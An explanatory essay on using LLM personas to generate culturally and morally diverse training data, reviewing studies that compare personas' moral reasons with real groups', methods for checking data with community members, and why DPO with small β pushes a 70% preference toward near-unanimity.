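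Now suppose the man at the door wants to kill your friend. Mill allows the lie, because he makes an exception for denying information to a wrongdoer when this would save someone from great and undeserved harm. Kant discusses almost exactly this case and still forbids lying. (Many later Kantians reject his answer, so even one tradition needs more than one persona.)

If a data set contained only the case of the embarrassed friend, its Kantian personas could give Mill's reason and still pass every check of their verdicts. A new model that learned to apply this reason would permit the lie to the killer and attribute that verdict to Kant. PLURAL has a similar risk, because the model that wrote its full replies was given the side to defend but not the respondent's reasons for taking it.

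### Same verdict, different moral grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people and models agree on a verdict but differ in their moral grounds. It used 500 short items from the existing ETHICS benchmark, 100 from each of its five parts. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, and so did seven models. In three of the parts, they also chose reasons from a fixed list. The list for everyday wrongdoing had ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect, and annotators could choose several.

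The three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. To compare reasons, the researchers divided the number of principles that both sides chose by the number that either side chose. If a person picks harm and promise-keeping and a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3. Where annotators had to choose a single main reason, the table shows the share of pairs that agreed.

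| Reasons compared | Among people | Between people and models | Among the leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing: principles | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Excuses for neglecting a duty: principles | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Excuses for neglecting a duty: main reason | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Fairness: main reason | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The overlap of 0.35 between people's reasons and the models' is only modestly below the 0.42 overlap among people themselves, which is a fairer comparison than the 88% agreement on verdicts. The 0.35 also pools all seven models, so the leading three may have come closer to people. The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants diverse data, because the leading models chose much the same principles as each other. A developer who used all three might get less variety in moral reasons than three people would provide.

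People and models can reject the same excuse for different reasons. In one item, someone says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. In another item, someone who should walk the dog soon says they walked him yesterday. All three annotators called this excuse irrelevant. Several models called it morally wrong, and one accepted it. Across all the excuses, people most often gave irrelevance as their main reason (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

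To summarise such differences, Machidon and colleagues calculated

Deviation(*G*, *p*) = (1/|*R*<sub>*p*</sub>|) Σ<sub>*r*</sub> |*P*<sub>*G*</sub>(*r* | *p*) − *P*<sub>H</sub>(*r* | *p*)|.

Here *R*<sub>*p*</sub> is the list of reasons for part *p* of the benchmark, *P*<sub>*G*</sub> is each reason's share of all the reasons that model group *G* gave, and *P*<sub>H</sub> is its share among people. Suppose there are three possible reasons, with these invented shares:

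| Reason | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Promise-keeping | 30% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Respect | 20% | 40% | 0.20 |

The deviation is (0 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3 ≈ 0.13. If the list had seven more reasons that nobody used, the same disagreement would score only 0.04, so developers shouldn't compare scores from lists of different lengths. The formula also doesn't account for which items the reasons belong to, so a model could cite promises only on the wrong items and still score a perfect 0. A developer therefore needs the item-by-item overlap as well.

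Machidon and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini agreed with people's verdicts almost equally often, but Gemini's reasons differed considerably more from people's. A developer therefore can't tell from verdict scores which model's reasons are closer to people's. The study used no personas, and its five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so it shows only that matching verdicts can come with different reasons. The researchers suggest that these differences may lead to different answers in new cases, but they didn't test this.

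### Which considerations move a persona's choices

A developer can learn something about a persona's reasons without asking for them, by changing the details of a dilemma and seeing which changes affect the persona's choice. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, did this with millions of people. They chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't save everyone, in scenarios that varied the characters' age, sex, social status and other features. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave 10,000 such scenarios to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models answered as personas from seven pairs of opposites, such as conservative and progressive or very religious and not religious.

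The researchers estimated how strongly nine considerations affected each persona's choices, then measured the distance between the two personas in each pair across all nine. Real conservatives and progressives made similar choices, but GPT-4o's versions were 0.48 apart, much further than its other pairs. Its conservative persona favoured people of higher social status, and its progressive persona people of lower status. Real participants leaned slightly towards higher status whatever their politics, so GPT-4o gave its progressive persona a reason that real progressives didn't act on in these dilemmas.

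The models are old, and Llama 2 gave a usable answer in only 7% of cases when given a conservative persona and 6% when given a religious one. The experiment also recorded only choices, so it can show that status mattered to a persona, but not whether the persona would defend this by appealing to merit, authority or usefulness to society.

### Reasons that fit the label

When personas give reasons, these often follow familiar patterns. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had four models take on 500 personas and judge 131 relationship dilemmas from an online forum. Each persona combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The researchers scored the answers for concern with care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal personas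 put more on care and fairness. Female personas stressed care, male personas stressed authority, and Chinese personas stressed authority and sanctity. When personas with opposing views debated each other, those on the libertarian left made more emotional appeals, while those on the authoritarian right relied more on credibility and authority.

The political differences match well-known findings in moral psychology, which Liu and colleagues treat as encouraging. But a model that had only been trained on descriptions of those findings would produce the same pattern. The people who originally judged the dilemmas left no demographic information, so nobody could check whether, for example, the Chinese personas reasoned like Chinese participants. Group averages are also a poor guide to individuals, since many conservatives would settle a family quarrel by asking who got hurt.

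Personas sometimes give their demographic label as the reason for their view. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025), models playing different people explained their answers about conspiracy theories. Older personas mentioned their age, retirement and experience, women mentioned family and religion, and men mentioned military service. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found the same pattern in free-text answers about immigration. A developer can easily check for this by counting how often a persona's reasons repeat words from its description, although some of those mentions will be natural.

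### Right conclusion, wrong reason

Two experiments suggest that personas can reach human-like conclusions for different reasons than people have. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) told 12 models to endorse or reject a moral value, then gave them a political test with 62 propositions. One value was deontology, the kind of duty-based ethics that Kant defended. Averaged over the models, endorsing it moved the answers 1.49 points to the left on economic questions and 0.68 points towards the libertarian side on social ones. Among people the researchers tested, those who endorsed deontology differed from those who rejected it in the same directions, by 1.34 points on economic questions and 1.52 on social ones.

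The models also gave a brief reason for each answer, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well these reasons drew on the assigned value. Depending on how the prompt framed the task, the average rating was 4.36 to 4.49 for care and 1.74 to 2.12 for deontology. When the assigned value was deontology, the models' average conclusions moved the way people's did, but their reasons had little to do with duty.

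This evidence is only suggestive. Individual models moved in quite different directions on deontology, GPT-4o may be bad at recognising duty-based arguments, and a handful of questionnaire items may not have conveyed the value clearly. Yuan and colleagues also compared people and models only on their political positions, not on their reasons.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared the motives that models and people attributed to a character as well as their moral judgments. They gave five models personas specifying age, gender and whether the person was a student, then a story about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. Most of the models, like the two human samples, judged the doctor who reported it more favourably, but their ratings of her motives differed from people's.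 On a six-point scale, people rated the reporting doctor's desire to help others no higher than the silent doctor's, while every model rated it higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the reporting doctor's hostility towards a colleague 0.66 points higher than the silent doctor's, while the difference in the models' ratings ranged from −0.38 to +0.49 points.

These are motives that the raters saw in the doctor, not their reasons for judging her. The gap would still matter if the story changed. People who saw more hostility in the doctor tended to think less of her character, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. If a new version revealed that she had a grudge, people might turn against her while the personas went on admiring her. The personas' own traits had little effect on the ratings, since even a 16-year age difference changed them by at most 0.22 points.

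### Comparing personas' reasons with a real group's

*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison with real groups. It used two sets of texts, one testing common sense and the other asking whether film reviews were positive. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their answers. They came from six groups: younger and older African American, Hispanic and white people. Three models did the same tasks, both without a persona and with personas matching the annotators' age and ethnicity.

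Giving the models personas did not significantly improve how well their answers or highlighted words matched those of the corresponding group. With or without a persona, the models' highlighting was most similar to that of older white annotators. The personas' highlighting was also similar to one another's, with agreement scores between 0.63 and 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

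In a third task, the models decided whether social media posts were hateful, offensive or normal. Of 21 personas, 11 significantly improved Mistral Medium's labels, but none significantly improved the highlighting on any model, and several made it worse. A developer who checked only the labels would have thought the Mistral personas were working. Personas without formal education used much simpler language than highly educated ones, and one began, "I ain't never been to school much". But personas with different levels of education highlighted largely the same words, so their different language wasn't evidence of different reasoning.

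Highlighted words record a person's reasons only crudely. Two people can both highlight "stole" when one is thinking of the victim and the other of the law. Findings from film reviews also may not apply to moral dilemmas.

A short literature search found no study that compares a persona's moral reasons with those of real members of a minority. One may exist, but for now a developer has no good evidence that a simulated member of a small religious community gives that community's reasons. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it, reporting that models bring up religion for abstract questions about existence but underuse it as a practical guide to relationships, grief and everyday moral choices. PLURAL excludes survey questions on religious belief and practice, so its data would do little to correct this.

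### Stated reasons and what produced the answer

A model generates the reason in its answer just as it generates the verdict, and the reason may have had no influence on the verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on this problem, including 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave fluent explanations that misrepresented what had driven their answers.

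Kasat and colleagues also tested 13 models on six classic dilemmas, such as whether to steal food or break a promise. Other models sorted the justifications into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. About half of people's reasoning falls into stage 4, where rules and social order matter most, compared with only 10% of the models' reasoning. The models' average stage hardly changed between dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 to 5.61. Some models also justified their choices with lofty principles that didn't fit those choices.

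The researchers go too far in describing the responses to different dilemmas as logically indistinguishable, because two answers can belong to the same stage and appeal to different principles. The only persona they tried was a moral philosopher, who could be expected to talk about universal principles anyway, so the result doesn't show how a simulated bus driver would argue. Developers can still check whether their own personas all give the same kind of reason. If the bus driver, the nurse and the student all appeal to human dignity, the data contains only one kind of moral reasoning.

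The reasons a persona states matter in training data even if they had no effect on the generating model's verdict, because the new model will learn from them. They should therefore resemble the reasons that members of the group give. But a persona that gives plausible reasons may still not reach the group's verdict on the next dilemma. A developer has to check this by giving the persona changed versions of the dilemma. Members of the group should answer them too, because people can also misjudge their own reasons.

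### The changed-detail test

Several reasons support answering yes to the earlier question of whether to give up a job to look after a mother who can no longer live alone. Two small changes to the question can distinguish between these reasons.

| Reason for saying yes | "She left when I was a baby" | "My sister would gladly do it" |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude for being raised | Much weaker | Little change |
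| A religious duty to honour parents | Little change | Little change |
| She needs care and has nobody else | Little change | Much weaker |

The table lists predictions, and members of the group may not match them. Suppose a survey of a religious minority and a set of personas produced the following shares of yes answers (the numbers are invented).

| Version | Members | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
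| She left when I was a baby | 76% | 35% |
| My sister would gladly do it | 74% | 70% |

On the original question the personas are perfect. To score the changes, let Δ<sub>H</sub>(*d*) be how far changed detail *d* moves the members' share from the original, and Δ<sub>M</sub>(*d*) how far it moves the personas' share. The error over a set of details *D* is

(1/|*D*|) Σ<sub>*d*</sub> |Δ<sub>M</sub>(*d*) − Δ<sub>H</sub>(*d*)|.

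The members moved by −4 and −6 points and the personas by −45 and −10, so the average error is (41 + 4) / 2 = 22.5 points. The personas' verdicts seem to depend on gratitude, while those of most members do not. As with changes of wording, the developer should count how many individuals change their verdict.

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this design, though it studied policy views instead of personal morality. Its 54 participants first answered a questionnaire about healthcare, surveillance or housing rules. They rated how new details would change their opinion, for example if cameras kept their footage for only two days, and how much reasons such as privacy mattered. A chatbot then interviewed them about the thinking behind their views. GPT-4o scored 75% at inferring people's current views from the interviews but 63% at predicting their responses to new details.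 A small group who answered again two weeks later scored 85% and 86% against their own earlier answers. Giving models more of the interview tended to help them infer current views but made almost no difference to how well they predicted changes.

A full test with a minority would go as follows.

1. **Recruit members who disagree with each other.** Some should have traits that pull in different directions, as religious progressives do. According to *Justice After Identity* (2026), personas of this kind are especially informative, because a single stereotype can't generate their commitments. With 100 members, a share of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so detecting small shifts may take several hundred.
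2. **Write the dilemmas and changed details with members' help.** Outsiders may not know which details matter to the group.
3. **Collect verdicts and reasons.** Members explain their verdicts in their own words before seeing any list of reasons. They answer the changed versions in a later session, so that they are less likely to repeat themselves for the sake of consistency.
4. **Build the personas from other information.** The models must not see the members' answers to the test. They answer every version in a new conversation.
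5. **Code the reasons blind.** Coders from inside and outside the community sort the reasons without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.
6. **Compare the results with suitable controls.** These should include the model without a persona, a persona from the majority, and each member's persona scored against a different member. The overlap between two members' reasons shows how much agreement to expect.

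The controls matter because convincing reasons can make predictions less accurate than no reasons at all. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asked 94 Indian women how likely they were to buy three sunscreens, and why. They then gave a statistical model different sets of reasons to help it predict the women's ratings. On 30 deliberately difficult cases, its average error on a five-point scale was 1.28 points with the women's own reasons, 1.76 with no reasons, 1.85 with reasons shuffled among the women, and 2.28 with reasons generated by a language model. The language model tended to repeat the selling points in the product description, even for women who had rejected them. A persona could similarly respond to a moral dilemma by repeating whatever considerations the question mentions.

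Personas would pass if their reasons overlapped with members' reasons about as much as members' overlap with each other, their verdicts shifted in response to the same details as members' verdicts, and they beat all the controls. If only the reasons matched, the model would have learned the community's vocabulary without learning when to apply it. Personas whose verdicts shifted as members' did, but whose reasons didn't match, could help predict verdicts, but their written arguments would be unsuitable for training.

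A developer who can't run the full test for every group can start by having only the personas answer the changed versions of a question, which requires no human answers. A few dozen group members can then answer the versions that changed the personas' verdicts most, since a wrong reason would do the most damage there. The training data should also include some changed versions with verdicts from real members, so that the new model learns where people who agreed on the original question disagree.

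## Checking the data with members of the simulated communities

People who belong to a simulated community can notice a false detail, a patronising tone or a missing point of view that nobody thought to measure. How useful their judgments are depends on who takes part and what the developer asks them.

### Members answer before they read

A basic check has four steps.

1. **Recruit members, including dissenters.** If one in five members of a religious community accepts divorce, a random panel of 40 will contain only about 8 of them, so the developer may need to look for more.
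2. **Collect the members' own answers.** They answer the questions privately, before they see any simulated text.
3. **Ask for ratings.** Members read simulated answers mixed with real answers from other members, without labels.
4. **Ask for corrections.** Members fix or reject faulty answers and say what was wrong, such as a false fact or a reason nobody in the community would give.

Reading a fluent simulated answer first could influence members' own answers. Answering first also protects members who disagree with the majority. Most of the panel might reject a simulated defence of divorce because "none of us would say that". If 8 of the 40 members have just defended divorce themselves, the developer knows that the view exists and can ask those 8 whether the simulation argues for it as they would.

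The corrections can become DPO pairs, with the member's version as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. If the member changed only the faulty part, the two answers will otherwise be nearly identical.

*'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), which examines language models as substitutes for interviewees, recommends this kind of member checking but warns that reading a distorted version of your own life can be distressing. Members may also find it hard to voice disagreement. The paper advises researchers to be prepared to stop using the model if the feedback is bad enough. The developer should therefore decide in advance what rejection rate would rule the data out.

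### Which question to ask

| Question | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is this typical of us? | What members believe about their group | Rewards stereotypes |
| Do I agree? | The rater's own view | Favours the majority, and a faithful answer can lose |
| Could one of us have written this? | Whether a single answer is plausible | Can't detect missing views |
| What is missing? | Gaps in a whole set of answers | Depends on who is on the panel |

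Suppose 60% of a community thinks adult children should house their parents and 40% disagrees. One data set has the right proportions, and in the other every persona says yes. Members compare a random answer from each. In 60% of pairs both answers say yes, and members split evenly between them. In the other 40%, the accurate data set supplies a no. Everyone knows that yes is the more common view, so everyone picks it as more typical. The stereotyped data set wins

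0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 70%

of the comparisons. If members choose the answer they agree with, it wins 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 54%. Asking whether a member could have written each answer doesn't separate the two data sets at all, because every answer in both is plausible. Members can see that the dissenters are gone only if they read a whole batch and say what is missing.

Asking whether a person or a model wrote a text is a poor substitute for asking whether a community member could have written it. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants expected AI-written personas to be stereotypical, so they mistook some stereotypical human-written personas for AI work and some lifelike AI-written personas for human work. *PersonaFactory* (2026), which rewrites user requests in the style of different personas, has raters judge authorship, plausibility and caricature separately. The raters are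 AI experts who know the language variety in question, but they aren't necessarily members of the group a persona represents.

Members may also find a simulation accurate and still not want it. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), 228 Black Americans rated passages of African American English without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They answered separate questions about whether a passage sounded like something a Black American would say, whether it seemed to mock the dialect and whether it would offend them coming from a chatbot. They found the models' text as authentic as transcripts of real interviews. But in a separate survey, 104 Black Americans tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings and wanted to choose for themselves when a model used the dialect. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), African American evaluators rated text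 chatbots lower the more features of the dialect the chatbots used.

### PLURAL's evaluators

Agarwal and colleagues asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to judge models trained on PLURAL. The evaluators saw the models' answers, not the synthetic triplets, so their judgments are only indirect evidence about the data.

Each evaluator read 10 dilemmas, such as whether to compete with coworkers for a promotion. Each dilemma came with two models' answers, shown in random order, and evaluators chose the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The table shows the estimated probability that they chose the answer from the model trained on PLURAL.

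| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model (104 evaluators) | 0.72 | 0.58 (not significant) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Model trained on people's preferences, from the Community Alignment data set (72 evaluators) | 0.62 | 0.52 (not significant) | Not tested | 0.57 (not significant) |

Evaluators did prefer the tuned model to the untuned one, but this is little evidence that they saw their own values in its answers. Agarwal and colleagues also asked which answer better matched the evaluator's own values, but they report only the results on typicality because they considered the sample too small to estimate a population's personal values. One evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. This person would choose harmony on the typicality question. If most evaluators felt the same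 way, a model could easily win their votes by repeating their country's reputation, even if few of them shared the values it describes.

A developer could test for this by asking outsiders the same question. If Brazilians pick the "typically Japanese" answer as often as Japanese people do, the question is measuring Japan's reputation. Evaluators can also choose an answer for familiar details that don't express any value. One evaluator called an answer "quintessentially Indian" because it suggested a WhatsApp group for planning a family reunion.

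Agarwal and colleagues used the 36 prompts, out of 900, on which an automated judge had scored the two models furthest apart. This selection doesn't favour either model, but it probably made the preference larger than it would be across all 900 prompts.

The evaluators also differed from the populations they represented. About 74% were men and 55% were under 30. The Japanese evaluators covered a wide range of ages, but 52 of the 68 Indians were under 30, and none of them was as old as PLURAL's simulated rice farmer, who is over 60. Agarwal and colleagues point out that asking evaluators about their country as a whole reduces this problem, but young men's beliefs about their country may also be wrong.

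### Groups that recruiters can't reach

Agarwal and colleagues also trained models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but the recruitment platform Prolific had too few participants there for a human evaluation. The only evidence that those two models improved comes from an AI judge's scores. This problem is likely to be common, because people who seldom use the internet are unlikely to join an online panel. They also write little of the text that models learn from, so data that simulates their views may need the most checking.

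Even when a platform has enough members of a group, they may not be representative of it. *ModelCitizens* (2025) used Prolific to recruit people to judge harmful comments about their own communities. Its Jewish raters were 90% male, and 93% of its raters for comments about women were Christian. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, couldn't find enough non-binary people through university mailing lists, Slack and X, so they recruited three through a paid service. Community organisations, interviewers who speak local languages and telephone interviews can reach people these channels miss, although an organisation's contacts may share its outlook.

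Researchers sometimes ask relatives and professionals instead of community members. For *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), ten caregivers and therapists assessed simulated people with Down syndrome and noticed infantilising language and exaggerated cheerfulness. Their feedback was useful, but they can't say whether a person with Down syndrome would recognise the views expressed. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson point out that such substitution has a history of going wrong. For example, caretakers and relatives may advocate medical treatment for autism, while autistic people's preference for accommodation and less stigma goes unheard.

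An AI judge can't safely replace community members either. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), AI systems rated comments to disabled people as less toxic than disabled people did, and rated ableism (prejudice against disabled people) inconsistently. If a developer can't recruit members of a group, they should label that group's data as unchecked.

### How many judgments a check needs

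Suppose members compare simulated answers from two methods, and the developer wants to know whether they prefer one. If the true preference is 60%, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% when the number of independent judgments is about

*n* = (1.96 √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194.

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size, so detecting a preference of 55% takes about 783 judgments.

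Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because someone who likes direct advice, for example, will keep choosing the more direct answer. If each person makes *m* judgments and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the developer needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many judgments as if they were all independent.

| Judgments per person | Correlation | Total judgments | People |
|---|---|---|---|
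| 1 | None | 194 | 194 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 369 | 37 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 718 | 72 |

Asking each person for several judgments still reduces the number of people needed, which helps with small communities. But these numbers cover only one group, so a developer who wants a result for dissenters or older members needs a separate sample of each.

In Brazil, 40 evaluators made 400 comparisons with the untuned model. If those comparisons had been independent, the preference of 0.58 would have been 3.2 standard errors above 0.5 and clearly significant. Agarwal and colleagues correctly allowed for repeated ratings by the same person and of the same prompt, and found that the preference was not significant. The 400 comparisons therefore carried no more information than about 150 independent ones.

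### A ceiling set by members themselves

Members will reject some real answers from their own community, so developers shouldn't expect them to accept every simulated answer. The developer can find a ceiling for the acceptance rate by measuring how often members accept real answers from other members, and a floor by measuring how often they accept outsiders' imitations of the group, like those Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson collected.

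Suppose members say that "one of us could have written this" about 80% of real answers, 72% of simulated answers and 50% of outsiders' imitations. The simulation has covered

(72 − 50) / (80 − 50) ≈ 73%

of the distance from outsider to member. All three kinds of text should have the same length and similar polish, or members may reward good writing. With a small panel, "no significant difference" from the ceiling can hide a large gap.

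The ceiling on agreement can be low, even among people with the same type of disability. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had 110 disabled people mark ableist language in AI-written stories about characters with their own type of disability. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.175 among people with reduced mobility to 0.396 among people with intellectual or learning disabilities. All the participants had a degree and some training on diversity or disability, so a broader sample might have agreed even less.

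Disagreement among community members is a reason not to settle each case by majority vote. In one story, a blind character feels a sense of accomplishment as the smell of freshly brewed coffee fills the room. A third of participants in the second part of the study called the sentence ableist, and a majority vote would have discarded their objection. The researchers instead kept any phrase that at least two people had marked for a similar reason.

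In the second part of the study, more than 100 disabled people compared the combined human notes with notes by GPT-4o, believing that both came from AI. They agreed with the two sets about equally often, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's overall and 23.4% preferred the human ones, partly because GPT-4o's were clearer and better structured. A developer who only asked which text members preferred might have concluded that the model understood ableism better than they did.

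### The Collective Intelligence Project's framework

In *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, proposes a test that uses members' answers but doesn't ask them to read simulations. A model receives a group's demographic profile and the group's real answers to some questions. In one example, the group is young urban American women, 70% of whom find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable. The model then predicts what percentage of the group would choose each answer to a new question, such as whether bonds with chatbots are acceptable, and evaluators compare its prediction with the real percentages.

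The framework has three aims:

- accuracy, meaning correct predictions of a group's answers;
- adaptability, meaning that predictions improve when the model learns more about the group (da Silva and colleagues use the same word for differences between groups);
- representativeness, meaning that the model predicts equally well for all populations.

The human answers come from the project's Global Dialogues, which involved more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries during 2025, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*. Scoring the whole distribution penalises a model that gives every member the majority view. But a model that gives accurate percentages can still write stereotyped answers when it role-plays a member. The posts describe a pilot and don't give scores for any model.

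The project also calls for a "Volitional Turing Test", which an agent would pass if you couldn't tell its choices from your own. This comes closer to asking the people represented, but the posts don't explain how to run it. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) points out that there is no shared standard for "representative enough" either.

### What members have objected to

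In *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), 56 disabled people in 19 focus groups asked a chatbot for stories about people like them. In one story, a man in a wheelchair can't cross a street without a ramp until a little girl carries him. In another, a comedian earns enough to buy two new legs. Participants objected that the characters were passive, lonely and eager to be "fixed", and that the stories treated disabled people as inspiration for non-disabled readers. The chatbot also kept returning to wheelchairs and missing limbs. When one group asked about invisible disabilities, it wrote about a girl with no arms or legs. One participant said "the bot has a non-disabled mind". In *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024), 25 disabled people judged AI-generated images and also found that models reduced disabilities to a few archetypes.

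Participants in Gadiraju and colleagues' study rarely called the text offensive, so a filter for toxic language would have missed most of what they disliked. They proposed 33 other terms for rating it, including "dehumanizing", "violation of autonomy" and "stripping of identity". Many accepted negative stories if they were realistic and didn't make disability the cause of the tragedy. These objections matter for moral data because a story in which strangers decide what a disabled person needs also implies a view about whose wishes count.

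Gaba and colleagues showed 25 people ChatGPT's stories about buying a car, going to college and applying for jobs. Nine of the participants were non-binary or transgender, and they found the stories about non-binary characters condescending and written from a cisgender point of view. One objected that the text turned the person into "an object of struggle". Two of the eight men saw nothing wrong with the same kind of story, and at least one participant called it perfect, which is a good reason not to rely on outsiders to check such data. Some non-binary and transgender participants welcomed the neutrality of stories whose prompts mentioned no gender, while others felt it left them out.

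There is less evidence from religious and ethnic minorities. *Mod-Guide* (2026), which tested feedback on insensitive speech, had one expert from a Hindu minority and one from an Indigenous community judge models' answers about their communities. The Hindu expert thought most answers were somewhat correct. But two experts can't represent how varied their communities are, and the paper warns that prescribing a single viewpoint can be insensitive to the diversity of Hindu cultures.

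The studies of stories used models that are now several years old, and newer ones may make different mistakes. Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* that GPT-4o-mini still portrayed autistic people as socially dependent in simulated group conversations. None of these studies asked members to judge personas' answers to moral dilemmas, so a developer can use the objections to design a rating form but not to predict how members would rate the data.

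### Pay, consent and withdrawal

Studies pay members very different amounts. The last column below gives the approximate hourly rate.

| Study | Payment | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Hourly rate | $8 |
| Smith, Chilton and Bragg, first part | $4.50 for about 18 minutes, plus bonuses for some | $15 |
| Gaba and colleagues | $30 gift card for about 65 minutes | $28 |
| Gadiraju and colleagues | $450 for about three hours | $150 |

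Gadiraju and colleagues explain that their pay rate reflects participants' expertise, time and risk of reading something upsetting. Bonuses also matter, because people who use assistive technology may need longer to complete the same survey. Even at $150 an hour, a one-hour check with 37 people would cost $5,550, much less than generating and training on a large data set.

Community members need to give separate consent for rating text, for letting a developer train on their corrections and for letting a developer simulate them. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), in which programmers marked messages from simulations of themselves, offers a useful model for the paperwork. Its consent page lists every payment, who will read the data and how long the researchers will keep it. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) calls a simulation made without meaningful consent a "shadow twin".

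People who agree to be simulated should be able to see the simulation and change their minds. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped write an agent that represented their preferences on energy use. They received a copy of its description, could edit or delete it at any time, and had a month to withdraw from that stage of the research. The paper also warns that participating may lead people to trust the agent too much, so people who didn't help build it should evaluate it too.

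Withdrawal is harder once training starts, because deleting someone's persona and examples from a data set doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. The developer should label every example with the persona it came from, set the withdrawal deadline before training, and explain that later requests can only affect future models.

An invented persona represents a group, but it is not based on a real person who could withdraw it. A panel of the group's members could have the power to reject all of the group's examples, and a rejection after release would apply to future versions. Rejection would leave the group out of the data, and members are better placed than the developer to decide whether that is worse than being misrepresented. A panel that can only rate finished text has no say in whether to simulate the group at all.

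## Choosing a training method that does not average the views away

A model trained on data that contains every view in the right proportion can still give nearly everyone the same answer. Whether this happens depends largely on the training method.

### How DPO turns 70% into 99.98%

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the starting model gives them equally often. Seventy percent of the personas prefer A, and the rest prefer B. The developer removes the personas from the prompts and makes one DPO pair from each persona's preference, so 70% of the pairs favour A.

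Let *P* be the trained model's probabilities and *P*<sub>0</sub> the starting model's. DPO calculates a margin,

*m* = *β* [ln(*P*(A)/*P*(B)) − ln(*P*<sub>0</sub>(A)/*P*<sub>0</sub>(B))],

which measures how far training has moved the model towards A. The setting *β* controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. DPO assumes that a persona prefers A with probability σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>), a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. The result follows in four steps.

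1. The average loss over all pairs is −0.7 ln σ(*m*) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(*m*)).
2. Its slope is σ(*m*) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when σ(*m*) = 0.7.
3. This means that *m* = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847.
4. The starting model gives A and B equal probability, so the second logarithm in the margin is 0. Dividing by *β* and removing the remaining logarithm gives *P*(A)/*P*(B) = (0.7/0.3)<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

| Training | Ideal model's share of A | Share of B |
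|---|---|---|
| DPO, *β* = 1 | 70% | 30% |
| DPO, *β* = 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| DPO, *β* = 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| SFT | 70% | 30% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result and report that developers usually set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1. A small *β* shrinks the margin, so the model must change its odds enormously for the margin to reflect even a moderate preference.

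Ideally, SFT trains the model to give each view as often as it appears in the training data. If 70% of the examples contain A, the average loss is −0.7 ln *P*(A) − 0.3 ln(1 − *P*(A)), which is lowest at *P*(A) = 0.7. Unlike DPO's ideal result, this one doesn't depend on the starting model. If the starting model gave A 90% of the time, DPO with *β* = 1 would raise this to 95.5%.

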